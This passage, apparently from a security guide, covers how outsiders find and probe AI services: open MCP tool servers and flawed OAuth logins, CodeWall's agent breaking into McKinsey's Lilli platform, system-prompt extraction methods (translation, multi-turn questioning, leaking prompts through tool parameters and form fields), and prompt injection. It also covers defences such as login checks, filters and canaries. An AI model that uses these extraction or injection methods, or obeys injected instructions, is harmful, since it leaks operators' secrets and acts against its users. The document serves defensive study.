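The shop can remove needless detail with little effort by taking keys and internal names out of its website's code, shortening its error messages and checking which files its web server makes public. Santander Pelaez found scanners requesting the configuration files that coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor create. Customers don't need these files, which can contain server addresses and sometimes keys. For model servers, Zenity Labs recommends a private network and a proxy that requires a login.

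Moving a service to an unusual port helps much less, because the group of seven addresses tried a list of 491 paths on every open port it found. CyberDesserts advises "Hardening, not hiding." Operators can also search for their own services in the scan engines, preferably in more than one, because during the same 72 hours Censys catalogued six of CyberDesserts' 13 decoy services and Shodan only one.

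GreyNoise and Pillar both recommend rate limits, which cap the number of requests a visitor can make. These limits discourage people who want free computing, but they do less to stop reconnaissance, which needs few requests. The eleven-day campaign GreyNoise recorded averaged about five sessions a minute across all the decoys. At Santander Pelaez's web host, all the AI-related probes came to about 200 requests, so a typical sender of handshakes could have made only a few.

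Alerts work best on requests that no genuine user would make, such as an MCP handshake sent to a host without an MCP server, or one visitor asking for dozens of different models. GreyNoise also suggests watching for the test questions. That may suit a private model server, but it would cause false alarms on a support chatbot, where customers often open with "hi".

*Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* recommends adding a fake server to the agent's configuration on a developer's machine. Only an intruder would have reason to contact it, so any contact is a strong warning that someone is already inside. On the open internet, GreyNoise's experience suggests that scanners will find any decoy within days, so a visit there is weak evidence of interest in a particular company.

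Decoys also distort counts of exposed systems. Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" with what looked like production settings and API keys, and concluded that it was probably a decoy or a fabricated test. In an earlier study, *Ollama Drama*, Censys suspected that many Ollama servers were decoys because their hosts ran implausibly many services. Excluding hosts with more than 45 services left about 10,600 exposed Ollama services.

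How well the shop can hide a service depends on who needs to reach it. If only staff use a tool server, the shop can take it off the public internet so that outsiders can no longer scan it. The shop can't do that with a customer chatbot, because every visitor's browser receives its address. Changing the address would not help for long, because browsers would receive the new one too. Zenity Labs advises operators to assume that outsiders can easily discover their AI systems and are already mapping them.

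## Endpoints and tool lists that answer without a login

If the web shop's tool server doesn't require a login, anyone who finds it can get a list of its tools and the details needed to call each one.

### How an interface describes itself

Most web services offer their functions through an application programming interface (API), a set of endpoints that other programs can call. API documentation lists each endpoint and the data it accepts and returns. If a company leaves this documentation public, strangers can read about functions meant only for staff.

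An MCP client can't know in advance which tools a server offers, so it asks for a list. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the server returns every tool's schema and description. Developers write the descriptions for a model, but a person can understand them just as easily. The entry for the shop's customer search might explain that the tool takes an email address and returns the customer's orders and delivery address. A stranger who reads it learns what data the shop holds and how to request it.

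Until the latest revision of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, a client had to complete the handshake before it could request the list. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries its own version information, and every server must support a discovery request that returns its identity, capabilities and supported versions. Clients can skip discovery and request the tool list immediately. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the maintainers made the change so that operators can run many copies of a server without sharing a record of each session. The change doesn't hide anything from strangers, although scanners that send only the old handshake may miss servers that support only the new revision.

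Open endpoints and tool lists are not flaws in themselves. The operator of a public weather service wants strangers to find and use its tools, and the shop could reasonably let anyone search its product catalogue. The server becomes vulnerable when it also offers a customer search without checking who is asking. The Model Context Protocol tutorial on authorization strongly recommends a check if a server handles users' emails, documents or databases, or if its operator needs to know who performed an action.

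Some servers complete the handshake with anyone but require a key before they list their tools. Others list their tools to anyone and require a key only to run one. The second arrangement protects the customer records but exposes the tool schemas, which an attacker could later use to write injected text for an agent that has the key.

A server that follows the protocol's login rules also reveals a little when it refuses a request. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the refusal includes an address where the client can find the login service and the permission the client needs, in this case to read files. The client can't start a login without some of this information, but operators can choose permission names that don't describe internal systems.

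### MCP's authorization rules since 2024

Some capitalised words have fixed meanings in specifications. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to the developer.

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, in November 2024, had no login rules. Its *Overview* (2024) states that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", though clients and servers could agree on their own methods. The first revision already included a way to run servers over the web, and the March 2025 revision replaced that method. For about four months, developers could put a server on the internet under a specification that didn't explain how to protect it. Padilla attributes today's open servers partly to this history, arguing that the designers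 had local servers in mind and specified network access later, although the first revision already covered it.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (*Key Changes*, 2025). OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The client sends the user's browser to a login page run by an authorization server. After the user logs in and agrees, the browser returns to the client with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client then attaches the token to every request it sends to the tool server.

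The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification made authorization optional. It recommended that networked servers that supported authorization follow its framework, and that local servers instead take their credentials from the machine they run on. If an operator required a login, the server had to refuse requests without one. The specification also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself with an authorization server it has not used before, so that users don't have to register each client by hand.

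In June 2025, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol separated the tool server, which checks tokens, from the authorization server, which issues them. Under the revised rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a protected tool server must publish the location of its authorization server and accept only tokens issued for its own use. Without that check, a token granted for one service could also work on another. According to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients must also name the server they want a token for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for others.

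In the November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the maintainers kept dynamic registration mainly for older systems. They preferred that clients identify themselves by a web address, where each client publishes its name and the addresses a login may return to. The July 2026 revision formally deprecated dynamic registration. It also requires clients to check that any authorization server named in a login response is the one they expected.

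Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol and in the draft as it stood in October 2026. Padilla is therefore right to describe OAuth 2.1 as optional. Zhou and colleagues describe it as mandatory for logins over the web since March 2025, which is true only for servers whose operators have chosen to use the protocol's own authorization framework. The network rules in the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommend "proper authentication for all connections", so someone who runs an open server on the internet is ignoring a recommendation but not breaking a requirement.

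IOActive (2025), a security consultancy, argued that the protocol should make authentication mandatory because its simplicity had led to many servers without basic protection. That rule would be awkward for local servers, which have no login page, and pointless for services that publish only public data. Padilla proposes a narrower change, that the software kits for building servers should turn OAuth on by default for any server on a network, so developers who want an open server would have to turn it off. Changing the kits would probably achieve more than changing the specification. The specification has required clients to use a protection called PKCE since March 2025, yet Zhou and colleagues found that most of the OAuth servers they tested let clients omit or weaken it.

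### How many servers answer strangers

In a measurement published in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 live servers (40.55%) offered their tools without any credentials, 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The open share may be somewhat too high, since servers that rejected requests without an MCP-style response may have failed the handshake test and so been left out. Zhou and colleagues also note that their search engines could miss servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks.

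The open server that exposed more than 5,000 customer records gave out names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, which received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. They had found it in a random selection of open servers, most of them apparently tests or demonstrations. They don't give the size of that selection, so the case doesn't show how often open servers cause such serious harm.

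Padilla's August 2026 study tested 414 of the 640 confirmed servers with a security scanner and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. The remaining 226 of the 640 had gone offline, rejected the tests or sent replies that the scanner couldn't use. Padilla acknowledges that they may differ from the audited group.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers measured | 7,973 | 414 audited, of 640 confirmed |
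| Main sources | Two scan search engines | Eleven, including directories and package registries |
| Servers that met the handshake with an authentication error | May be partly missing | Excluded |
| Without OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% |
| Without any credentials | 40.55% | 22.8% of 464 servers in the 21 July run |

Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% counts servers with no authentication, while Padilla's 91.8% counts servers without OAuth, including those that require a fixed key. Adding Zhou and colleagues' fixed-key servers to their open ones gives 69.55% without OAuth, which is the fairer comparison with Padilla's figure. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the samples. Padilla left out servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, which removed many of the protected ones.

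Padilla made the count most comparable to the 40.55% in only one run, when 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) let strangers run tools without credentials. That share is lower than Zhou and colleagues' figure, although Padilla's way of choosing servers should have made it higher. The reason isn't clear, but Padilla drew partly on directories of commercial services, whose operators may be more likely to require a key. The low share also suggests that many servers complete a handshake with anyone and ask for credentials only later. Padilla calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated" in the discussion, which overstates the result. The 22.8% is a better measure of how many servers in that sample a stranger could use.

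### What strangers can do with the tools

The danger of an open server depends on the tools it exposes. Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names, descriptions and parameters, to run operating system commands, and reported that none required authentication. Anyone who can run such a tool may be able to take over the machine. Padilla sent only harmless test commands, so the count reflects what the servers advertised. Some of the servers may also have been decoys.

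Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers after checking each by hand. Nineteen were public when the study appeared, and Padilla was withholding the other 49 to give maintainers time to fix them. One public case was an SQL injection in a document search tool. A test query confirmed the flaw by producing a much larger reply than a normal query did, and the maintainer has since fixed it.

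Another server had a tool that fetched any web address a caller gave it. A stranger could use such a tool to reach addresses normally available only to the server, including the cloud provider's metadata service, which can return credentials. Padilla inferred that the server could reach this service because a request to it took 11.9 seconds, while a comparison request took 0.3 seconds. This is fairly weak evidence, because a metadata service normally responds quickly and the delay could mean that the request got no answer. The flaw was still worth fixing, and the maintainer limited the tool to approved addresses.

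Padilla's program also flagged 38 servers for command injection and 29 for forwarding requests in this way. These counts are less reliable than the 68 reports because Padilla has not measured how often the program raises false alarms. One person did the whole study, including the manual checks.

### Weak logins

A login protects a server only if it works properly. Zhou and colleagues looked for mistakes in OAuth logins, but could test only servers that accepted dynamic registration, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised. From these they removed 387 duplicates and 573 servers they couldn't test, mostly because of company access rules or failed connections. They also removed seven that skipped the user's consent and 32 that needed no authentication despite publishing OAuth details, which left 119 servers.

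All 119 servers had at least one flaw. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address, the place where the login service sends the one-time code. An attacker could register a client with their own address and send a user a link to the genuine login page. If the user logged in and approved the request, the code would go to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and use the user's account. One affected server let coding tools read an application's error-monitoring data.

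PKCE is meant to make a stolen code useless. The client creates a secret, sends a value derived from it when the login starts, and must present the secret itself to redeem the code. In 81 of the 119 servers, an attacker could start a login without PKCE or with its weakest setting. Even strict PKCE wouldn't stop the registration attack, because the attacker starts the login and already holds the secret. Restricting return addresses helps, and so does showing the user where the code will go, which 72 servers failed to do.

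The sample makes the result look somewhat worse than it would for OAuth servers in general. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that let strangers register, and most of the flaws were in registration. They had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The counts for their nine types of flaw add up to 335, not the 325 the paper reports, but the difference doesn't change the pattern. For ethical reasons, they didn't take over real users' accounts, and they confirmed complete attacks only in controlled environments.

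A flawed OAuth login is still much better than none, because most of these attacks also need a victim who has an account, follows a link and approves a request. On a server with no login, a stranger can call the tool directly.

### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey runs an internal AI platform called Lilli, which its staff use to chat with a model, analyse documents and search more than 100,000 internal files. On 28 February 2026, an attack agent built by the security company CodeWall broke into it. CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that the agent started with a domain name, no credentials and no human help. The company adds that the agent had suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public policy on reporting security flaws.

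The agent found Lilli's API documentation open to the public. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require authentication. One of those 22 saved users' search queries in a database. The request contained pairs of field names and values. McKinsey's code handled the values safely but inserted the field names directly into the database command.

Developers can easily overlook field names because their own web page normally supplies them, but a stranger can change them by writing a request by hand. When the agent did so, the database's error messages repeated its text, which showed that the text had reached the command. The agent sent fifteen more requests, learning a little about the command's structure from each error, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says the agent could read and write the whole production database within two hours. The widely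 used scanner OWASP ZAP had missed the flaw, and so had McKinsey's own scanners during more than two years of operation.

According to CodeWall, the exposed data included:

- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- 728,000 files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches
- 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts and safety rules

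The agent combined the SQL injection with an insecure direct object reference to read individual employees' search histories. With this flaw, a system returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, as the web shop's order tool would if it accepted any order number.

CodeWall obtained Lilli's system prompts without asking the model for them or injecting any text into its input. The agent could also write to the database that held the prompts, so an attacker could have replaced them to give thousands of consultants distorted advice or to make the model put confidential information into its answers. CodeWall describes this as a possible attack and doesn't report changing any prompt. It warns that such a change would leave no log trail, but an operator can set up a database to record every edit.

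CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. McKinsey's chief information security officer replied the next day and asked for detailed evidence. The same day, the firm closed all the endpoints that had worked without a login, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall says it verified that the endpoints were closed, and it published its account on 9 March.

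The figures for exposed data and endpoints, the two-hour timing and the claim that no human helped all come from CodeWall. The company sells automated attack testing, and its article invites readers to become customers. CodeWall counts 57,000 accounts as "every employee on the platform" but gives McKinsey's workforce as a little over 43,000, so the total may include former staff or contractors. The counts also describe what the agent could reach rather than what it copied. CodeWall says it limited access to what it needed to confirm the flaws and their extent.

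Lilli's flaws were missing authentication, SQL injection and missing permission checks, all ordinary application security failures that are older than language models. CodeWall calls SQL injection one of the oldest types of bug. Protection against prompt injection would not have helped, since the attack never went through the model. The flaws were more serious on an AI platform because staff had typed years of work into it and its instructions were stored beside their messages. CodeWall recommends access controls, version history and integrity checks for system prompts, sensible precautions that companies already use for other important records.

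### Requiring a login and closing the documentation

The most reliable defence is to refuse any request without valid credentials unless someone has deliberately made the endpoint public. Lilli's developers had protected most of its endpoints, but the agent needed only one they had missed. Operators can test this defence by sending requests from outside without credentials. For an MCP server, this means trying the handshake or discovery request, the tool list and a harmless tool call, since a server may protect one and leave another open.

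The web shop's chatbot has to serve anonymous customers, but its tool server can still require a login because only the shop's agent needs to contact it. The login prevents strangers from reading the tool list directly or calling the customer search themselves, though a visitor could still persuade the agent to misuse a tool.

For a server that only one agent uses, a fixed key may be enough if it is long, random and secret. Padilla often found keys that were predictable or empty, which offered no more protection than an open server. OAuth suits servers that act for many users, and Zhou and colleagues advise their operators to limit return addresses, refuse logins without PKCE and show users exactly where the authorization code will go. They also recommend replacing dynamic registration with a newer method in which clients identify themselves by a web address.

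The July 2026 revision makes it easier to put such checks in front of a server. Each web request must now name the method and tool in its headers, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. Tool lists also carry a setting that controls whether shared caches may store them. An operator whose list requires a login should mark it private, or a cache might pass it to someone who hasn't logged in.

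A malicious website can use DNS rebinding to send requests to an MCP server on a visitor's computer, even if outsiders cannot reach that server directly. The technique makes the visitor's browser treat the local server as part of the site. MCP requires servers that use its web transport to check which site a request came from, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

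Taking documentation off the public internet is worthwhile but gives much weaker protection than closing the endpoints. Lilli's documentation gave the agent a complete map of the endpoints. Without it, the agent would have had to find them some other way, perhaps from the code of the platform's web pages, but the 22 endpoints would still have been open. McKinsey closed both the endpoints and the documentation. An MCP operator can't simply delete the tool list, because clients need it, but can require a login before the server returns it.

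## Getting an agent to reveal its instructions and tools

An attacker who can't call the web shop's tool server directly may still get its tool list from the chatbot. The model can repeat, summarise or translate its system prompt and tool schemas like any other text in its input, and an ordinary reply doesn't pass through the shop's permission checks. Researchers call this prompt extraction, and it was the goal of the attack Akdag presented at DEF CON.

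Developers often add a line telling the model to keep its instructions secret, but that line is only more text in the model's input, and no code enforces it. Training can teach a model to give the line more weight than a stranger's request, which makes disclosure less likely but still possible.

Agents within one product can differ in how readily they disclose their prompts. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code for its system prompt, and it immediately output 6,973 tokens of instructions. Its subagents, helper agents that it starts for particular jobs, refused at first but disclosed their prompts after the researchers had Claude Code question them more persuasively.

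### Plain requests, changes of form and long conversations

For an early study, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) wrote five plain requests for a model's prompt and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Extracting one prompt from a GPT-4 service cost less than a dollar. Developers have since trained their models to resist such requests. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried them on six coding agents running 2025 models, and most attempts produced nothing.

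Asking for the instructions in another form gets around some defences. Microsoft's Bing Chat was instructed not to discuss its instructions, and it refused a request in English. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with the same request in Japanese, then translated the answer back into English. They suspect that a filter blocked replies containing the prompt's exact words, which a Japanese reply would not contain.

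Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why reworded requests succeed. Training against disclosure covers the usual phrasings, so it may not cover an unusual format or an unfinished text that the model is asked to complete. Other requests exploit the model's training to be helpful, for instance by claiming authority or offering a favour in return.

Some attackers spread the extraction over many messages. Each answer stays in the conversation, so a request for slightly more looks like a continuation of what the model has already disclosed. Zheng and colleagues built a program that chooses among 14 single-message techniques and 14 longer patterns. It ranks each technique *s* by

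r̄ₛ + c√(ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the technique's average success so far, N is the total number of attempts, nₛ is the number made with that technique, and c sets how much the program favours experiment. The second term is large for techniques it has seldom tried. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, this method did as well after five attempts as random choice did after ten. A program that only repeated a plain request did no better with ten attempts than with three.

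*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first recovers a rough outline of the prompt, then works through its parts, basing each question on what it has already recovered. The program compares each answer with a template of a typical agent prompt and sends questions about whatever is missing.

### Working out a secret from answers and refusals

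An attacker may want only one fact from the prompt, such as the largest refund that the shop's agent can give without asking. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, describe how a series of harmless-looking questions can uncover such a secret. They measure the attacker's initial uncertainty about a secret S as its entropy, H(S), in bits. After T replies, O₁ to O_T, the attacker has learned

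I(S; O₁…O_T) = H(S) − H(S | O₁…O_T)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains. If each reply gives away at most ℓ bits on average, the attacker needs at least H(S)/ℓ replies to learn the whole secret.

Balashov and colleagues use the example of a nine-digit project code, which has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the attacker needs about 30 truthful answers. The shop's refund limit would take only six if the attacker knows it is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 64. A full system prompt contains much more information, so this method suits single facts better than long passages.

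Refusals can also leak information. If a chatbot declines to discuss a document it can read but says it knows nothing about one it can't, the difference confirms that the first document exists. The operator can reduce this leak by using the same wording in both cases. The formula also shows why a limit on each reply isn't enough, since an attacker with unlimited questions can combine many small leaks.

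The experiments are harder to rely on than the arithmetic. Balashov and colleagues simulated a corporate assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot and mostly tried to extract confidential documents, not system prompts. In one case, their attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. They don't name the model they attacked, so readers can't tell how old it is or whether a current model would give the same answers. The only model whose size they give had 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2025 standards, and they used it for a separate test of privacy during training.

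### Writing the prompt outside the chat

Some developers stop the model from writing free text in the chat. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an assistant in an unnamed administration product that assigned each message to one of a fixed list of tasks, such as adding a user or searching for a device. The model extracted the details from the message and filled in the form for that task. The chat then displayed a prewritten reply, or a general help message if the request fit no task.

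Testers at the security company Praetorian realised that the model still wrote the form's contents. They asked it to add a user, but to fill the email field with an encoded copy of the start of its instructions. The chat showed its usual confirmation while the encoded text appeared in the form. The field held only about 100 characters, so the testers requested the prompt in pieces until they had all of it. Every task that filled in a form had the same flaw, including the device search.

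An assistant that creates user accounts would normally require a login, so this probably wasn't an anonymous attack. An anonymous visitor could try the same thing if the web shop's public chatbot filled in a returns form. The visitor could read the result on screen without submitting the form.

Xie and colleagues used a similar route in coding agents. They connected their own tool to each agent, with a required parameter for the agent's internal instructions. The model often filled in this parameter with its system prompt when preparing a call to the tool, and the researchers read the value in the agent's interface or on their own server. They think this works because training against disclosure focuses on chat replies, while models treat filling in a parameter as routine.

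This attack needs an agent that accepts outside tools, which the shop's chatbot doesn't. Attackers can extract a coding agent's instructions by adding the tool to their own copy, without involving the victim's, because the vendor gives every customer the same instructions.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Language models can invent a convincing system prompt, and the attacker usually has nothing to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues relied on agreement between attempts, since a model is less likely to invent the same text repeatedly. They trained a classifier on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained by comparing it with the other attempts. When the classifier's confidence was above 90%, it was right over 90% of the time for most models and 80% of the time for the small Alpaca-7B.

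Zhang and colleagues also compared Claude 3 Sonnet's answers in several languages with a published version of its prompt. The answers agreed with each other, but they lacked three of the published sentences and had one extra. The researchers concluded that Anthropic had probably updated the prompt after that version was published.

Agreement between attempts is weaker evidence if a model gives the same vague answer every time. Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts, using both the same technique and different ones, averaged at least 0.7 in similarity of meaning, out of a maximum of 1. By this measure they succeeded on all 41 commercial models they tested. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim. Another 29% contained detailed rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful. Eleven of the models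 named the wrong developer.

Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards programs' requests to many providers. Developers who call a model this way normally supply the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to find. Such a model could still pass the test by describing its trained behaviour consistently.

Their checks against known text are more convincing. Their version of the prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the one that its developer, xAI, publishes. Their version for one of Claude Code's subagents scored 0.94 against a prompt that others had recovered from the software package. Across their tests with known prompts, agreement between attempts had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. That supports using agreement to judge accuracy when a prompt exists, but it doesn't help establish that a prompt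 exists.

### Measured success rates

The four main studies measured different things, so their figures can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Systems tested | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | Prompts with at least 90% of their tokens recovered | 68–95%, depending on the model; GPT-4 86% |
| Xie and colleagues | Six coding agents with 2025 models, 25 pairings in all | Share of the sentences recovered by any method | Tool parameter best in 18 pairings; no method recovered anything in five |
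| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, with known prompts | Similarity in meaning, up to 1 | 0.60–0.79 without a defence |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o with 150 prompts | Important terms recovered | 31%; best older method 20% |

The high rates in the first row come from older models and simpler prompts. Zhang and colleagues excluded prompts longer than 256 tokens from one of their three collections, while Li and colleagues included commercial prompts of 4,000 tokens or more. On six agents that operate apps and websites, where an attacker sees the agent's actions instead of its raw text, the older methods recovered none of the important terms in most cases. Li and colleagues' method recovered between 4% and 77% of them, depending on the agent. Their study is from November 2026 but used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

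Similarity scores can make a failed extraction look partly successful. Li and colleagues used a common measure of word overlap to compare an invented prompt with two altered versions. The version that reversed the prompt's meaning by adding "refuse to" before each action scored 84 out of 100, while the one that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 27. Measures of meaning have a similar problem. In Xie and colleagues' simulated agents, plain requests scored between 0.55 and 0.67, although they often returned only loose fragments or refusals. Zheng and colleagues' score of 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore represent a fairly small leak, though the two teams used different software to compare texts.

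The application around a model also affects the result. With GPT-5, no method extracted anything from four of the five agents that offered it. In the fifth, Cline, the tool parameter recovered every sentence that any method found. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot, however, chat requests recovered 87% of the known sentences and the tool parameter only 13%. Xie and colleagues think Google's filter was stricter with tool calls than with chat. These figures come from the best of ten attempts. The known sentences are those that at least one method recovered, so even 100% may not be the whole prompt.

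Two of the agents that Zheng and colleagues tested have public source code, which allows a firmer check of the results. The extraction scored 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. The newest models from the large American companies in any of these tests date from late 2025, and their successors may resist better.

### The dispute over secrecy

OWASP considers the leaked wording a secondary risk and advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. According to SC Media, its 2026 list ranks hidden context exposure eighth, down from seventh for system prompt leakage in 2025. Some developers seem comfortable with people seeing their instructions. xAI publishes Grok's prompt on GitHub, and the source code of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI is public.

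Zheng and colleagues regard extraction as reconnaissance for a later attack. An extracted prompt can reveal the exceptions to a rule as well as the rule. If the prompt allows detailed answers in an educational setting, for example, an attacker can claim to be a teacher. In one OWASP example, an attacker reads a prompt that forbids external links and running code, then writes an injection to get around those rules.

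Xie and colleagues put the names of each agent's tools, taken from the extracted prompts, into text meant to make the agent run a command. They also copied the prompt's formatting and avoided wording that seemed likely to trigger a refusal. They didn't run the same attack without the extracted details, so their results don't show how much those details contributed.

In a comparison by Li and colleagues, injected text succeeded against GPT-4o 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with the one their method had produced. But they also changed the wording of the attack, so the extracted prompt may not explain the whole difference. Success still rose to 41% with the output of an older method that recovered less than 1% of the important terms. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the new wording, or from adding any text that resembled a system prompt.

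How much a leak helps an attacker depends on what the tools allow. If the web shop's customer search returns only the visitor's own orders, an attacker gains little by learning its name and parameters. If it accepts any email address, the attacker can learn from the schema exactly what to request. Keeping the schema secret may delay that attack, but only a check in the tool's code will stop it. OWASP's advice is therefore the better basis for designing a system, even though its critics are right that a leak can save an attacker work.

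Companies may also want to keep their prompts secret for commercial reasons. Many products are a widely available model plus a prompt, so a competitor with the prompt could copy much of the product. Zhang and colleagues showed that an extracted prompt can also help identify the model. They gave the prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose answers were most like the service's. This identified the right model for 72% of 60 test services, versus 17% for random guessing.

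### Keeping secrets and rules out of the prompt

The most reliable defence is to put nothing in the prompt that would cause harm if a stranger read it. The web shop can store its database password where only the tool's code can use it, and enforce the refund limit in the refund tool. The model may still need to know the limit to answer customers, but an attacker who learns it can't exceed it.

OWASP also recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. The shop would give the public chatbot only the tools that anonymous visitors may use, and give the staff tools to another agent. Because the staff schemas would then not be in the public chatbot's input, no request to it could extract them.

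These measures also help if an attacker gets the prompt without going through the model, as CodeWall's agent did when it read McKinsey's prompts from a database. Defences that examine messages and replies don't cover that route.

### Secrecy instructions, detectors and filters

A line forbidding disclosure is easy to add, but its measured effect varies between tests. Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced the average similarity between the extracted and real prompts by only 6%, from 0.719 to 0.676, and that similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction that listed the known attack techniques and how to respond to them reduced the average by 18%.

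Li and colleagues recorded a much larger effect on specific terms. A secrecy instruction reduced the share of a prompt's important terms that their method recovered from 50% to 15%, while similarity in meaning fell only from 81% to 73%. The instruction seems to have protected details such as tool names better than the general sense of the prompt. They hadn't adapted their attack to the defence, as a determined attacker would.

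A classifier can screen visitors' messages before they reach the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1. This catches simple attempts efficiently but has limits against attackers who adapt over several messages, since each message may look harmless. Balashov and colleagues instead checked the whole conversation for signs of an attack, such as a run of closely related questions or repeated refusals. They report a detection rate of 96% in their introduction but 75% in their results table, both at a 5% false alarm rate, so it's unclear how well this worked.

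Filters on the model's output are more direct because they can compare a reply with the real prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one that returned an empty reply if any five consecutive words matched the prompt. It reduced the success of their original attack to zero on the three models they reported, including GPT-4. They then told models to put a symbol between the words, which broke up the matches and was easy to undo afterwards. This recovered most prompts from the largest Llama 2 model but almost none from the less capable Alpaca-7B, which couldn't follow the instruction.

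A filter can undo the encodings that its developer expects. Balashov and colleagues' filter decoded the reply before checking it, so it flagged a confidential file that their simulated attacker had extracted as encoded text. But a developer can't anticipate all the many ways to disguise text, such as translation and paraphrase.

The filter also has to cover everything the model writes. In Praetorian's case, a check on the chat would have found only prewritten replies. Praetorian recommends validating each field, so that an email field accepts only an email address and a search field rejects encoded text. Ordinary code can do this, applying the same rules whatever the model outputs. Validation works best for narrow formats, because a field for notes or delivery instructions has to accept almost anything. Praetorian also suggests using a second model to check for leaks and setting alerts for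 random-looking strings or many similar requests.

### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary, is text that the operator puts in the prompt and uses nowhere else. If it appears in a reply, a form field or a tool call, the prompt has almost certainly leaked. The operator's code can search for it without storing the prompt in the filter. False alarms should be very rare. Balashov and colleagues used a related method, planting fake secrets in their training data and raising an alert if one appeared in the model's output.

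Encoding defeats markers as it does other filters, because a translated or scrambled reply may not contain the exact string. An attacker can also request only part of the prompt, which may not include the marker. Placing several markers throughout the prompt helps detect partial leaks but not translated ones.

Markers are still useful after an attack. If the shop puts a different marker in each version of its prompt, it can tell from a copy that turns up online which version leaked and roughly when. If an alert fires during a conversation, the shop can block the reply, end the session and check the tool log for anything the visitor has tried since.

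## Prompt injection as the step that takes control

In the earlier stages, the attacker collects information such as an address, a tool list or a system prompt. Prompt injection makes the agent act for the attacker. The model outputs a tool call that the attacker wants, for example to refund an order, send an email or read a customer's record, and the operator's code runs it. The attacker still has no account on the system, so the agent's permissions determine how much harm the call can do.

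David C recommends estimating that harm by assuming that the attacker can call the agent's tools directly. For the web shop's public chatbot, which can look up orders and give small refunds, the worst case might be thousands of undeserved refunds. For the staff agent, it includes the attacker copying the customer database.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions as the agent's user. The agent acts with the credentials the shop gave its chatbot, which are the same for every visitor. The attacker gains only the access those credentials allow beyond what an anonymous visitor should have. If the order tool requires both an order number and the matching email address, the attacker can't get more from it than an honest visitor could. If it accepts an order number alone, the attacker can read other people's orders.

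In indirect injection, the agent reads the attacker's text while working for someone else, so it acts with that person's permissions. The attacker can reach far more this way, but has to guess what the victim will ask for and usually can't see the agent's reply.

| How the text arrives | Who is using the agent | Permissions the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Typed into a public chatbot | The attacker | The chatbot's own, the same for every visitor |
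| Public form or support ticket | An employee who asks about it later | The employee's, or those of a staff service account |
| Web page | Anyone who asks an assistant to read it | The reader's, including connected accounts and stored memories |
| Email | The owner of the mailbox | The owner's, often covering the whole mailbox |

The Salesforce flaw ForcedLeak let attackers submit instructions through a form. Web pages and emails also let an attacker reach many victims at once. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Attackers have hidden instructions in characters that software doesn't display, in text that matches the background colour, and in images and audio.

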